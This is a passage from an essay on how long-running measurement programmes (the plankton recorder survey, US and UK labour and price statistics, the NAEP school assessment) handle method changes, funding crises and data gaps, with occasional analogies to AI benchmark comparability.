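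The survey doesn't control the ships, and they have become faster. Batten, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *CPR sampling*, describe the modifications to the recorder as relatively minor but report a steady increase in towing speed. Faster towing might change the recorder's depth, and the plankton differ with depth. Gamble, Hays and Hunt (1993), in *The Status of Plankton Populations in the Northwest European Shelf Seas*, report tests with depth sensors in the North Sea. Between 8 and 16 knots, speed made no difference to the depth. However, the recorders travelled at about 7 metres rather than the 10 metres generally assumed, and individual readings ranged from 2 to 14 metres. The tests used recorders with a tail design introduced in the late 1970s, so they don't establish how deep the older ones went.

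Gamble and colleagues were less reassuring about the amount of water. In trials with a flow meter, only about half the expected volume passed through the recorder, and they began to suspect that 3 cubic metres was an overestimate. An error that is the same every year cancels out of a trend, but this error can vary because plankton clog the silk most when they are abundant. Suppose a bloom doubles the number of animals from 100 to 200 per cubic metre. If 3 cubic metres of water passed through each time, the silk would catch 300 animals and then 600. If clogging cut the second volume to 2 cubic metres, the second catch would be 400, and the doubling would look like an increase of a third.

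In another experiment, Hays put a finer net behind the silk to collect whatever slipped through. The recorder caught copepods, a common group of small crustaceans, about as well as theory predicts for a 270-micrometre mesh. Researchers can use this result to estimate what share of animals of each size the silk retains.

*How well does the Continuous Plankton Recorder (CPR) sample zooplankton?* (Richardson, John and colleagues, 2003) tested the CPR against the Longhurst Hardy Plankton Recorder in the northeast Atlantic. Batten and colleagues concluded that the ratio between two devices' catches seems consistent for any one species, so researchers can calculate conversion factors. Each species needs its own factor because animals differ in size and in how they behave near the device. A single factor for all plankton would fail for the same reason that the average shift in Terminal-Bench scores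 was wrong for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

Sampling routes change when ships or funding change, and no conversion factor can fill in an area that nobody sampled. Sampling in the northwest Atlantic lapsed, then resumed in 1991. Gamble and colleagues checked three common kinds of plankton and found most of them near their earlier levels, but this couldn't rule out a fall and recovery during the gap. Researchers often deal with uneven coverage by discarding data. The *Mismatch* study, for example, used only the most consistently sampled areas.

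Changes in how species are named and grouped can also look like changes in the sea. If analysts start to separate two species they used to record as one, a careless user of the data may think a new species has arrived. Some categories therefore remain broad. *Paradoxical regional contrasts in the resilience of marine zooplankton to climatic warming* used data on eight types of copepod, only four of which analysts had identified to species level. One of the others was a mixture of two genera.

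The most subjective measurement is the phytoplankton colour index, an analyst's judgement of how green the silk looks. Gamble and colleagues considered it internally consistent as long as the analysts were consistent, but warned against reading it as an absolute amount of phytoplankton. The index correlated significantly with chlorophyll only in samples without large phytoplankton cells.

### Why the survey kept silk and microscopes

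Hardy knew from the start that the recorder would sample only one depth and would catch mainly robust organisms. Other large surveys sampled on a regular grid of stations, which merchant ships can't do. By 1991, acoustic and optical instruments could also record plankton continuously. UNESCO's *Monitoring the Health of the Ocean* (1991), a plan published jointly with the foundation that ran the survey at the time, called these methods exciting but noted that they did not necessarily involve counting species.

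This was a serious drawback for a series made of species counts. An optical sensor might estimate the total amount of plankton better but still not show that a warm-water copepod was replacing a cold-water one. Running both instruments together for any length of time would not help, because the new one doesn't collect that information.

The survey added electronic instruments to the recorders to measure conditions in the water, while the silk collects plankton as before. SAHFOS's *2017/8 Annual Report* lists three types of instrument, one of them carried on nine routes. If a sensor fails or a better model comes out, the plankton series is unaffected.

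### The funding crisis of 1988

The survey cost about £300,000 in the 1988–89 financial year, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a government body that funds environmental science, paid about half, and the fisheries ministry contributed up to £140,000. NERC then decided to stop paying from 1989–90 to concentrate on research it considered a higher priority, much as the NSF had tried to stop funding Keeling's measurements.

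Plankton in the North Sea and northeast Atlantic declined for about 30 years from the late 1940s. In 1984 survey scientists found the first signs of a reversal but wanted more data before calling it a trend. Later analyses confirmed the reversal. If the survey had closed a few years earlier, its record would have ended before the reversal appeared.

The fisheries ministry kept the survey going. It was paying for the work by July 1989 (Hansard, 1989), and a year later a minister told Parliament that it had renewed its contract for two more years at £150,000 a year because it used the data for fisheries and environmental protection (Hansard, 1990). NERC had compared the survey with other possible research, whereas the ministry was a customer that would have had to do without the information if the survey had ended.

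This still covered only about half of the 1988–89 cost. The ministry therefore promoted an international trust, which became the Sir Alister Hardy Foundation for Ocean Science (SAHFOS), a charity to continue the survey. The minister credited his department with persuading scientists abroad. Gamble and colleagues credit an international effort in which the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental science body, played a major part. SAHFOS began operating in Plymouth in 1990, according to CPR Survey's *Sir Alister Hardy (1896-1985) Inventor of the CPR*, and took responsibility for the survey in April 1991. Its supporters from 1991 to 1993 included the European Commission, UNESCO's oceanographic commission, and government agencies or laboratories in Canada, France, Iceland, the Netherlands, the US and the UK, where NERC was again a supporter.

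Having many funders reduced the damage any one of them could do, but the foundation had to keep finding money. Two British ministries paid about 40% of the core survey's costs in 1997, according to Hansard's *Plankton recording*. CORDIS's *Commission funds 67-year-old project* reports a European grant for the core programme in 1999. The foundation's 2017/8 report still marked some routes as "seeking funding".

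In April 2018 the survey became part of the Marine Biological Association, a research organisation in Plymouth that still runs it. The National Oceanography Centre's *Continuous Plankton Recorder Survey* lists NERC among the survey's sources of funding, and the CPR Survey also reports an urgent NERC grant to study the effects of marine heatwaves. NERC, the research council that withdrew in 1988, thus supports the survey again, though partly through grants for new questions that the old data help to answer.

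### Going back to old samples

Budget cuts had damaged the survey before 1988. Analysts originally identified the species of every fish larva. *A Resolution to the Blue Whiting (Micromesistius poutassou) Population Paradox?* reports that funding cuts in the late 1970s ended this, and from the early 1980s analysts recorded only that larvae were present, not their species. This gap is easy to miss because the ships kept collecting samples.

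The survey had kept the larvae, though. In the late 2000s the British government paid for specialists to identify archived larvae from an area around the British Isles, which let researchers study blue whiting, a commercially important fish, in years when nobody had counted it. This filled the gap only for that area, but it would have been impossible without the archive.

Richard Thompson and colleagues used the archive to study plastic pollution, which the survey's founders had never considered. For *Lost at Sea*, published in *Science* in 2004, they searched old samples from two routes, from Aberdeen to Shetland and from the Scottish islet of Sule Skerry to Iceland. They found microscopic pieces of plastic in samples from as early as the 1960s, and significantly more in later decades. Much smaller particles would have slipped through the silk, so the samples can't give the total amount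 of plastic in the water. But the mesh was the same throughout, so the increase is much more credible than one found by comparing a modern plastic survey with scattered older reports.

An archive can also help when staff change, because a new analyst can recount an old sample and compare the results. In AI testing, preserving a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets researchers give an old model a new test. Neither kind of archive is complete. *Spatio-temporal persistence of zooplankton communities in the Gulf of Alaska* notes that the preservative and the turbulence inside the recorder cause fragile organisms to be poorly sampled, and later analysts cannot count animals that fell apart on the silk.

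### Should a long survey change its methods?

Ecologists disagree about how strictly a long-term programme should hold to its original protocol. In 2009, David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed adaptive monitoring, in which a programme starts from clear questions and revises its questions and methods as knowledge grows, provided that the changes leave the core record intact. UNESCO had already taken a similar position on the CPR in its 1991 plan. It saw no need to keep the same instrument forever, and described the task as moving to future technology without losing "the multidecadal time series".

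The best argument for adapting a method is that an unchanged one keeps missing the same things. In the 1980s the colour index showed that phytoplankton were growing for more of the year in parts of the North Sea. Gamble and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they suspected very small plankton, which don't survive on the silk as recognisable cells. Fifty more years of identical sampling would have recorded the longer season without revealing which organisms caused it. A survey may also have to adapt to keep its funding, however consistent its data are. Gamble and colleagues thought this one had to supply more quantitative data to other research programmes to survive.

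Defenders of a fixed protocol can reply that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. In the late 1970s, identifying fish larvae must have seemed unnecessary to the survey. A change of method also affects each species differently, so a proper overlap needs enough samples of each one, in different seasons and regions. This is expensive for a survey that has struggled to pay for a single set of samples. If the overlap is too small, the conversion error may be about as large as the slow trends the survey exists to detect.

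Both sides want to protect the core record, so in practice they disagree mostly about what belongs in it and how much evidence should be needed to change it. The CPR's experience supports adding instruments freely and replacing them very reluctantly. It also suggests that refusing to change anything is not enough, since the ships sped up without anyone at the survey deciding this. Even a programme with a fixed protocol needs people to test whether its instrument still works the same way, and Gamble and colleagues did much of that testing only after 60 years.

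### The removal of American ocean sensors in 2026

A funder can also justify closing a programme by describing the closure as adaptation. The Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI), funded by the NSF, uses more than 900 sensors to measure conditions in the Atlantic and Pacific. Associated Press' *National Science Foundation reverses decision to dismantle oceans-monitoring network after outcry* (2026) reports that the network had operated for about a decade and was due to run for another 15 to 20 years. Associated Press puts the construction cost at $386 million, while other reports put it at $368 million.

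The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut the Ocean Observatories Initiative's annual funding from about $39 million to $8 million, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Begins Dismantling Major Ocean Observation Network*. The network was shrinking before the NSF announced its removal. Three floating observatories off Washington state came out of the water in September 2025 (Ryan 2026, *Ocean observatories go dark off Pacific Northwest coast*). The initiative's *OOI Community Status Update* describes reduced sampling at two remote arrays to make their equipment last longer.

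On 21 May 2026 the NSF announced that it would remove all in-water equipment from four of the five arrays, leaving only the one connected to shore by cable. Scientists told the Associated Press that the decision came without warning or scientific review. Vergano (2026), in *Trump administration reverses course on plan to dismantle ocean monitoring network*, quotes an NSF spokesperson who said the agency wanted a "nimbler approach" that would support new priorities and emerging technologies. Lindenmayer and Likens would hardly call this adaptive monitoring, because the plan removed the old instruments without running them alongside new ones first.

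Eleven senators from both parties objected in a letter in mid-June. Three days later, on 18 June, the NSF cancelled further removals and promised to put back the equipment it had taken from the Endurance Array, off Oregon and Washington. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the reversal to the reaction in Congress, although no law required it. The decision came too late to avoid a gap at the Endurance Array. According to KLCC's *Trump administration halts dismantling of ocean-monitoring system* (2026), researchers heard the news while unloading the last of its six buoys onto a truck.

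Putting the equipment back is slower than removing it, partly because researchers have to wait for space on a suitable ship. In July, the Ocean Observatories Initiative's *NSF Advances Endurance Array Redeployment* (2026) scheduled underwater gliders for that summer, several moorings for early October and the full array for spring 2027. In *Northwest's yanked ocean observatories start to return to sea* (Ryan, 2026), Ed Dever, the array's project scientist, said of the gap that "we'll never know what the story was". Sensor readings aren't backed by an archive of unexamined samples, so nobody can recover data for the missing months.

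The network's long-term future is still uncertain. In a letter of 30 July published by the Office of Senator Murkowski (2026), two senators warned that doubts about the budget were making it hard to keep the staff who maintain the equipment. In August the NSF asked the public what the agency should observe in the future, as a first step towards a review by an expert panel. One question in NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2026) is how to balance developing new technologies with collecting more data with established ones.

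The CPR Survey was in some ways easier to rescue than the OOI. It was cheap, it used merchant ships that were already sailing, and when its largest funder left, another was already paying nearly half the cost. The OOI needs research ships and tens of millions of dollars a year, and depends on one agency. Its supporters had to change that agency's mind, because no fisheries ministry was ready to take over the funding.

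## Unemployment and price statistics

The plankton survey survived the crisis of 1988 because a ministry used its data. Unemployment and price statistics have far more users. Governments raise pensions in line with consumer prices, investors own bonds whose payments follow a price index, and central banks consider both prices and unemployment when they set interest rates. But over the decades people start to buy different goods and use words differently, so statistical offices have to change their methods while these users are relying on the results.

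### The 1994 change to the US unemployment survey

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The survey began in March 1940 and has produced more than 900 monthly reports since then, according to a BLS history. The sample is about 60,000 households. Each household takes part for four months, takes eight months off and returns for four more, so three quarters of the households in any month also took part the month before. This overlap makes estimates of monthly changes more precise.

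The two agencies introduced a new questionnaire in January 1994 after eight years of work. The old wording dated from 1967, according to Polivka and Miller's *The CPS after the Redesign* (1998). The manual told interviewers to ask anyone who seemed to be a homemaker, "What were you doing most of last week—keeping house or something else?" A woman with a few hours of paid work might easily have answered that she was keeping house. Most people had also once used the word "layoff" for a temporary break before the employer called them back, and the survey's definition still assumed this. By the late 1980s, most people meant a permanent job loss. The question had changed without anyone editing it, as had the Terminal-Bench tasks that relied on outside software.

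The agencies had known about some of these problems for years. A national commission recommended changes in the 1970s, and the agencies tested several of them in the 1980s but didn't adopt them because they lacked the money for an overlap sample large enough to measure the changes' effect.

This time the old and new questionnaires overlapped. From July 1992 to December 1993, interviewers used the new one on a separate sample of 12,000 households a month, while the CPS continued with the old one. The parallel survey found more unemployment than the CPS did. In a 1994 notice, BLS put the expected increase from the redesign at 0.45 percentage points, which is large for an unemployment rate. In September 2025, a monthly change of 0.21 points was enough to be statistically significant, according to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*.

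### How the overlap misled

In January 1994, the agencies swapped the questionnaires: the CPS changed to the new one, and households in the parallel survey got the old one until May. The parallel survey's unemployment rate was still higher than the CPS rate, though it should have been about half a point lower if the new questionnaire raised the rate by that much.

Polivka and Miller concluded that something about the parallel survey itself had raised its results. Call that effect *P*, and call the effect of the new questionnaire *M*. Their estimates imply these gaps between the surveys:

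| Period | CPS | Parallel survey | Parallel survey minus CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to December 1993 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | *P* + *M* ≈ 0.49 points |
| January to May 1994 | New questionnaire | Old questionnaire | *P* − *M* ≈ 0.33 points |

*P* is half the sum of the two gaps, about 0.41 points. *M* is half their difference, about 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.076, so the new questionnaire may not have changed the overall rate. Polivka and Miller's actual calculation also allowed for errors that carry over from month to month.

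The correction matters when comparing 1993 with 1994. Unemployment averaged 6.8% in 1993, which is equivalent to 7.3% on the new questionnaire by the first estimate but 6.9% by the later one. If the new survey had shown 6.9% in 1994, the first conversion would have implied a fall of 0.4 points that never happened.

The cause of the parallel survey effect is unclear. The parallel survey's sample design came from a survey of crime victims. Supervisors said that its interviewers had fewer households to cover than CPS interviewers, which gave them more time to pursue people who hadn't responded. Interviewers and respondents may also have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment.

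Polivka and Miller had to assume that each questionnaire had the same effect before and after the swap. This may not have held, because 88% of the households in January 1994 had already answered the other version, which might have influenced their answers. But that influence should have faded as new households joined, and the gap between the surveys hadn't shrunk by May. A separate estimate based on employers' payrolls and unemployment insurance claims also put the effect of the changes at about 0.08 points.

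The overall effect was small, but the effects on particular groups were large. The new questionnaire raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 or older by 69%, probably in part because interviewers now asked retired people directly whether they wanted a job. It raised the measured share of women with jobs by 0.84 percentage points, or about 750,000 women. The share of workers in part-time jobs rose by about 10%, while the share working part time for economic reasons, such as being unable to find full-time work, fell by about 20%. No single conversion factor would work for all of these, so Polivka and Miller calculated one for each group.

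BLS provided the factors only to help researchers compare periods and did not apply them to its official figures, so the published series still changes method in January 1994. NOAA could recalculate old CO2 values from its pressure and temperature files, but BLS cannot redo old interviews with different questions.

An overlap measures the difference between two instruments only if everything else is the same. The swap exposed a difference that a longer parallel survey would have measured more precisely without revealing its cause. AI evaluators can avoid part of this problem by running the same model on both versions of a test, whereas the CPS and the parallel survey needed different households. But evaluators can still create a parallel survey effect if, for example, they watch runs of the new version more closely and restart more of those that crash.

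### How a price index changes its basket

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. If *p* is the price of each item and *q* is the quantity in the basket, the index in month *t* is

*I*(*t*) = 100 × Σ *p*(*t*) *q* ÷ Σ *p*(0) *q*

where Σ means adding up over all the items and month 0 is the starting month. The quantities stay the same, so only prices can move the index.

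The basket can't stay the same forever. One from 1990 would include camera film but not smartphones, and its cost would be a poor measure of what people pay today. Statisticians therefore use surveys of household spending to update the basket. They can't compare the cost of the new basket directly with that of the old one, since the new basket may be cheaper only because it contains less.

Chain-linking solves this with an overlap of one month, in which statisticians price both baskets. From then on, they multiply the old index by the change in the cost of the new basket since the link month:

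*I*(*t*) = *I*(link) × Σ *p*(*t*) *q*(new) ÷ Σ *p*(link) *q*(new)

Imagine an old basket of 20 loaves of bread and 12 DVD rentals, and a new one of 20 loaves and three months of a streaming service:

| Month | Old basket | New basket | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 20 × $2.00 + 12 × $5.00 = $100 | | 100 |
| December, year 1 (link) | 20 × $2.20 + 12 × $5.00 = $104 | 20 × $2.20 + 3 × $12.00 = $80 | 104 |
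| December, year 2 | | 20 × $2.25 + 3 × $13.00 = $84 | 104 × 84 ÷ 80 = 109.2 |

Comparing $84 with $100 would suggest that prices fell by 16%. The linked index correctly shows a rise of 4% in the first year and 5% in the second, because it compares each basket's price only with the same basket's earlier price.

Chain-linking ignores any benefit from the switch. If streaming gives people the same films for less money, they are better off in the link month, but the index stays at 104. The method would also work less well for test scores because, unlike prices, they have a maximum. A model that already scores 95% can't improve by 10%.

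### Chain drift

It might seem best to update the basket as often as possible. But frequent links can cause chain drift, in which the index moves away from the level that a direct comparison would give. In this example, coffee is on sale for a month, and statisticians use each month's purchases as the basket for the next link:

| Month | Coffee | Tea | Packs bought | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
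| 1 | $4 | $4 | 10 coffee, 10 tea | 100 |
| 2 | $2 | $4 | 20 coffee, 5 tea | 100 × 60 ÷ 80 = 75 |
| 3 | $4 | $4 | 10 coffee, 10 tea | 75 × 100 ÷ 60 = 125 |

Every price in month 3 is the same as in month 1, yet the index is 25% higher. When coffee gets cheaper, the index uses a basket with 10 packs of coffee. When the price goes back up, the basket has 20 packs because shoppers stocked up during the sale, so the rise counts for more than the fall.

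If the first basket had been used in all three months, the index would have gone from 100 to 75 and back to 100. Statistical offices therefore usually keep a basket for at least a year and try to link in the new one in a month when prices and purchases are fairly normal. They can also check for drift by comparing two distant months directly.

Errors can build up for other reasons in any series made of successive links, including linked school tests and METR's joined trend. If a test has been revised five times, running the original model on the latest version directly checks the five links.

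### The UK survey that people stopped answering

The UK's unemployment rate comes from the Office for National Statistics' Labour Force Survey. Allwork.Space's *U.K. delays labor market survey overhaul to 2027 after years of data problems* (2026) reports that the survey's response rates fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. This can change what the survey measures even if every question stays the same, because the people who still answer may be more or less likely to have jobs than those who don't. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that respond less, such as young people, but this doesn't correct the bias that arises if unemployed young people respond less than employed ones.

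In October 2023, ONS suspended publications that used the survey. *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation*, by the UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), attributes the suspension to concerns that the results were unrepresentative and unreliable. ONS said at the time that it planned to bring the data back in December and that a new survey was the long-term solution.

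The new survey, the Transformed Labour Force Survey (TLFS), is answered mainly online and has taken much longer than ONS hoped. investingLive's *There are still issues plaguing labour market data transformation* (2024) quotes a July 2024 statement from ONS that challenges remained before it could switch with confidence. Reuters reported that ONS later aimed for a launch in November 2026, but an assessment in July 2026 found the survey wasn't ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) gives November 2027 as the most likely date, if another full assessment in July 2027 supports it. ONS changed the survey's design in April 2026, and response improved at first. Because households answer in several waves, ONS needs more time to learn how the changes affect the results.

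Until then, ONS is running both surveys. A long overlap should make the link more reliable, but McKeown and Lambert acknowledge that running both reduces the quality of each. Earlier in 2026, ONS had too few telephone interviewers for the LFS and completed fewer interviews than it expected. The shortfall hardly changed the headline figures but noticeably affected estimates of hours worked. ONS partly blamed the difficulty of running two of the country's largest household surveys at once. In April 2026, OSR was still asking ONS to publish an analysis of how the two surveys' results differ.

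Repairing the old survey has also made its results harder to compare. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* reports that the LFS showed 314,000 more employees in the three months to August 2026 than a year earlier, while payroll data showed 92,000 fewer. The ONS said improvements to the survey had probably raised the growth estimate. If the earlier sample missed some employed people and the improved one includes them, the employment estimate rises even if actual employment has not changed.

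The payroll figures come from employers' reports to the tax authority, so they don't depend on whether households answer a survey. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes research that links these records to LFS responses. This lets ONS study how employment is related to whether people respond, and estimate what the results would be if the survey's weights used payroll information. ONS doesn't yet know whether it will use the method in official statistics, but it already recommends using administrative data to assess changes in employment.

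Payroll records can't replace the survey, though, because they leave out the self-employed and don't show whether someone without a job is looking for one. In November 2026, *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (Curtis, 2026) noted that the official unemployment rate had fallen to 4.6% over three months. In that time, the number of employees on payrolls fell by 32,000 and the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose.

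### Rules against political interference

ONS's problems are mostly technical, but governments also have a reason to prefer some results over others. The UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics are meant to keep that preference from affecting the figures. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the ten principles in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under them, statistical agencies should choose their methods on scientific and professional grounds, explain their sources and methods, and be free to comment when others misuse their figures. The principles aren't binding, so the protection depends on national law.

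In the UK, a 2007 law created a statistics authority that answers to Parliament rather than to ministers. US law gives the BLS commissioner a four-year term but allows the president to end it early. Other rules limit a commissioner's control over the numbers. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, a major change of method requires a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and a period for public comment.

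BLS also publishes its revisions. It releases its first estimate of the number of jobs each month before all the employers in the sample have replied, then updates the figure in the next two months. Users can see how much each estimate changed, which makes quiet manipulation harder. Publishing revisions also means that BLS regularly has to announce that its earlier figures were wrong.

In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a jobs report showed weak growth in July and very large downward revisions for May and June. He accused her of manipulating the report but gave no evidence. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a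 BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026.

There is no sign that the dismissal changed the figures. BLS later reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. A few hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, BLS published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Matsumoto told senators that the commissioner is the only political appointee at BLS and that career staff must approve any change to data or methods. The agency's procedures seem to have protected the data even though the law did not prevent the commissioner's dismissal.

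This protection depends on having enough experienced staff who can object without losing their jobs. By one estimate, more than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026 after layoffs and resignations. The administration had also disbanded committees of outside experts who advised the agency. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees will extend to statisticians.

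A shortage of money can also damage a series without anyone breaking a rule. In 2025, BLS reduced the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 detailed indexes of producer prices. Mutikani describes the agency as underfunded for years under both parties, so the problem predates the dismissal.

### The missing month of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, the US government shut down for 43 days because Congress had not approved its funding. The Labor Department's shutdown plan required only one of about 2,000 BLS employees, the commissioner, to work, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Recalls Staff to Ready September CPI Report by Month's End*.

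Nobody interviewed households for the October unemployment survey, so the series has a gap for the first time in its history. McEntarfer, who was out of office by then, said there was no conspiracy. Wiseman, in *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*, quotes her explanation that firms could supply their October payroll data later, but the household survey could not be done retrospectively.

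The shutdown affected November too. Interviewers started a day late and had twice as many households as usual to interview for the first time, which takes longer. The response rate was 64.0%, the lowest on record, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months. A change in the unemployment rate now had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, partly because of the low response and partly because the change was measured from September. BLS calculated the 2025 average from 11 months and warns that it isn't strictly comparable with other years' averages.

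The price index had a missing link in its chain. For most goods, BLS reused September's prices for October, then compared them with the prices that staff collected in November. This removed the error in goods prices after a month. Rents took longer because BLS divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each one twice a year. To get the change for a single month, it takes the sixth root of the panel's change over six months:

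rent index this month = last month's index × (rents now ÷ rents six months ago)^(1/6)

BLS had no October rents, so it reused the same panel's April rents. The ratio was therefore 1, and the rent index stayed at 438.212. Each later month's index built on that figure, so the index remained too low until staff surveyed the panel again in April 2026. They compared the new rents with the reused ones, which were a year old, so that month's increase included the growth BLS had missed in October and the index caught up.

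Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of BLS later recalculated rent inflation using other methods. One used November's change for October as well, and another used the panel's average growth since 2021. The published figure for the 12 months to March 2026 was 2.56%, while the alternatives gave 2.81% to 3.11%. By April, all the results were between 2.79% and 2.81%.

BLS knew that rents had probably changed, but it used the old figures because its documented procedure required this when no current data existed. It had no time to test another method or hold a public consultation, and it worried that a last-minute judgement could look like manipulation. Following the rule made rent inflation look too low for six months. Still, a predictable error that anyone could check was probably better than an improvised estimate, because a president had accused the agency's head of manipulating figures only a few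 months earlier.

The shutdown may also affect future baskets. BLS uses its Consumer Expenditure Surveys to decide how much weight each item gets, and it collected no data for them in October and November. Some of the interviews ask about spending in previous months, so BLS expects to have about 33% fewer reported purchases for July and October and 66% fewer for August and September.

### What the users could protect

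The government made an exception to the shutdown for Social Security. The Social Security Administration uses prices from July to September to set the next year's increase in pensions and other benefits. BLS had collected September's prices before the shutdown, and it recalled some staff to finish the index. BLS's *September 2025 CPI Release Rescheduled* (2025) says that the release would allow Social Security to meet its legal deadlines and that no other release would appear until the government reopened. The government didn't make a similar exception for collecting October's prices. If the shutdown had started a month earlier, the benefit increase would have lacked one of the three months of prices used to calculate it.

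Investors had a large financial interest in the October figure, as the market for US government bonds linked to the index was worth $2.1 trillion, according to Kitco's *US government shutdown may prompt first-ever workaround for inflation-protected bonds* (2025). The rules for these bonds already covered missing figures. NISA's *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report* explains that the Treasury converts the latest 12-month inflation rate to a monthly rate and applies it to the last published index. September's index was 324.800, and a monthly rise of about 0.25% gave 325.604 for October.

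*Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* announced that the US Treasury's substitute index for October was final, even if BLS later published an actual one. Mondo Visione reports that ISDA, a derivatives trade association, recommended that private inflation contracts use the same substitute. The actual index for November was 324.122, lower than the Treasury's figure for October.

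The substitute kept payments going and prevented disputes, but it also meant bondholders didn't need BLS to collect October's prices. Such a rule can cover a short gap, but it relies on a recent measured inflation rate, so it would grow less accurate over time if the index stopped.

Central banks have no such substitute, since they use the figures to learn what is happening in the economy. Their reliance on the figures didn't protect the data either. The Federal Reserve held its last meeting of 2025 before the November price index came out, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025), so it had no official consumer price index for any month after September.

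The Bank of England has waited longer for reliable unemployment figures. It uses the LFS to assess the job market and has publicly criticised the survey's quality. Criticism from such an important user probably helps explain why ONS keeps paying for two surveys at once, but it can't raise the response rate. If ONS meets its current schedule, the new survey will replace the LFS four years after the suspension.

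## The US national school assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a set of tests that the US government has given to samples of schoolchildren since 1969. Like an AI test, it consists mainly of questions. These can leak, and teachers can prepare pupils for them.

NAEP's longest series allows comparisons between children tested half a century apart. *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that 13-year-olds read no better in the latest round, which ended in March 2025, than in 1971. Mathematics scores for the same age group rose 21 points from 1978 to 2012 but have since lost most of that gain. These comparisons are valid only if a point on the scale means the same in every round, which was not the case in 1986.

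### From percentages to scores

NAEP's founders didn't want it to have scores. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016), a history written for NAEP's governing board, explains that they planned to publish questions with the percentage of pupils who got each one right, much as newspapers report opinion polls. After the first rounds in reading and mathematics, NAEP released about half the questions. It never reused released questions, and it kept the rest secret for the next round.

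Readers struggled to interpret hundreds of separate percentages, so NAEP began to report averages for groups of questions. But the groups changed as new questions replaced the released ones, and an average could rise just because the replacements were easier. The stock of old questions was also running out. NAEP released about a third of the questions from the second mathematics test. If it released the same share of old and new questions, only a third of the original set was still secret after two rounds (1/2 × 2/3).

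In 1983 Educational Testing Service (ETS), a non-profit test maker, took over the assessment. It introduced scores based on item response theory, a statistical model that puts the difficulty of questions and the ability of pupils on one scale. Previously, pupils in some subjects had listened to the questions on tape, so everyone in the room needed the same booklet. ETS dropped the tape from the main tests and handed out many different booklets, each with two or three blocks of questions. Each block came first in some booklets, in the middle of others and last in others. Each pupil answered only a small part of the test, but the whole sample covered all of it.

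### The reading anomaly of 1986

Staff analysing the 1986 reading test found that 9- and 17-year-olds had done much worse than in 1984. The 17-year-olds' average had dropped by about as much as pupils normally gain in two years. But *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds had improved slightly. NAEP's tests in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar drop in reading. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem".

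NAEP delayed the results and looked for a mistake. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Staff also considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a testing day, had upset some pupils, but this didn't produce an explanation. The remaining possible causes were small changes in the test and in how pupils took it, but the existing data weren't enough to measure their effects.

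The Education Department appointed a panel under Edward Haertel, who later wrote the 2016 history. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that most of the panel thought the changes were responsible. The test took place 22 days earlier than in 1984, and pupils answered more questions about their backgrounds. Scores were also much more spread out than in 1984, which suggested that the changes had hurt weaker readers most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 results had been unusually high. Stricter graduation rules may have caused more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average score of the 17-year-olds who stayed.

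Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the panel, thought the fall was real. She argued that schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds, and that this may have hurt weaker 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to cause such a drop in two years. A change in teaching also doesn't easily explain why scores fell for 9- and 17-year-olds but not for 13-year-olds.

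### The experiment of 1988

To settle the question, NAEP created an overlap in 1988 by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils. Suppose the results had been:

| Year | Score on the 1984 version | Score on the 1986 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 290 | |
| 1986 | | 278 |
| 1988 | 290 | 281 |

Reading scores appear to fall by 12 points from 1984 to 1986. But in 1988 the newer version of the test gave scores 9 points lower than the older one. If it had the same effect in 1986, 9 of the 12 points came from the change in the test, and pupils' reading got worse by only 3 points. The calculation is the same as for AI models A and B.

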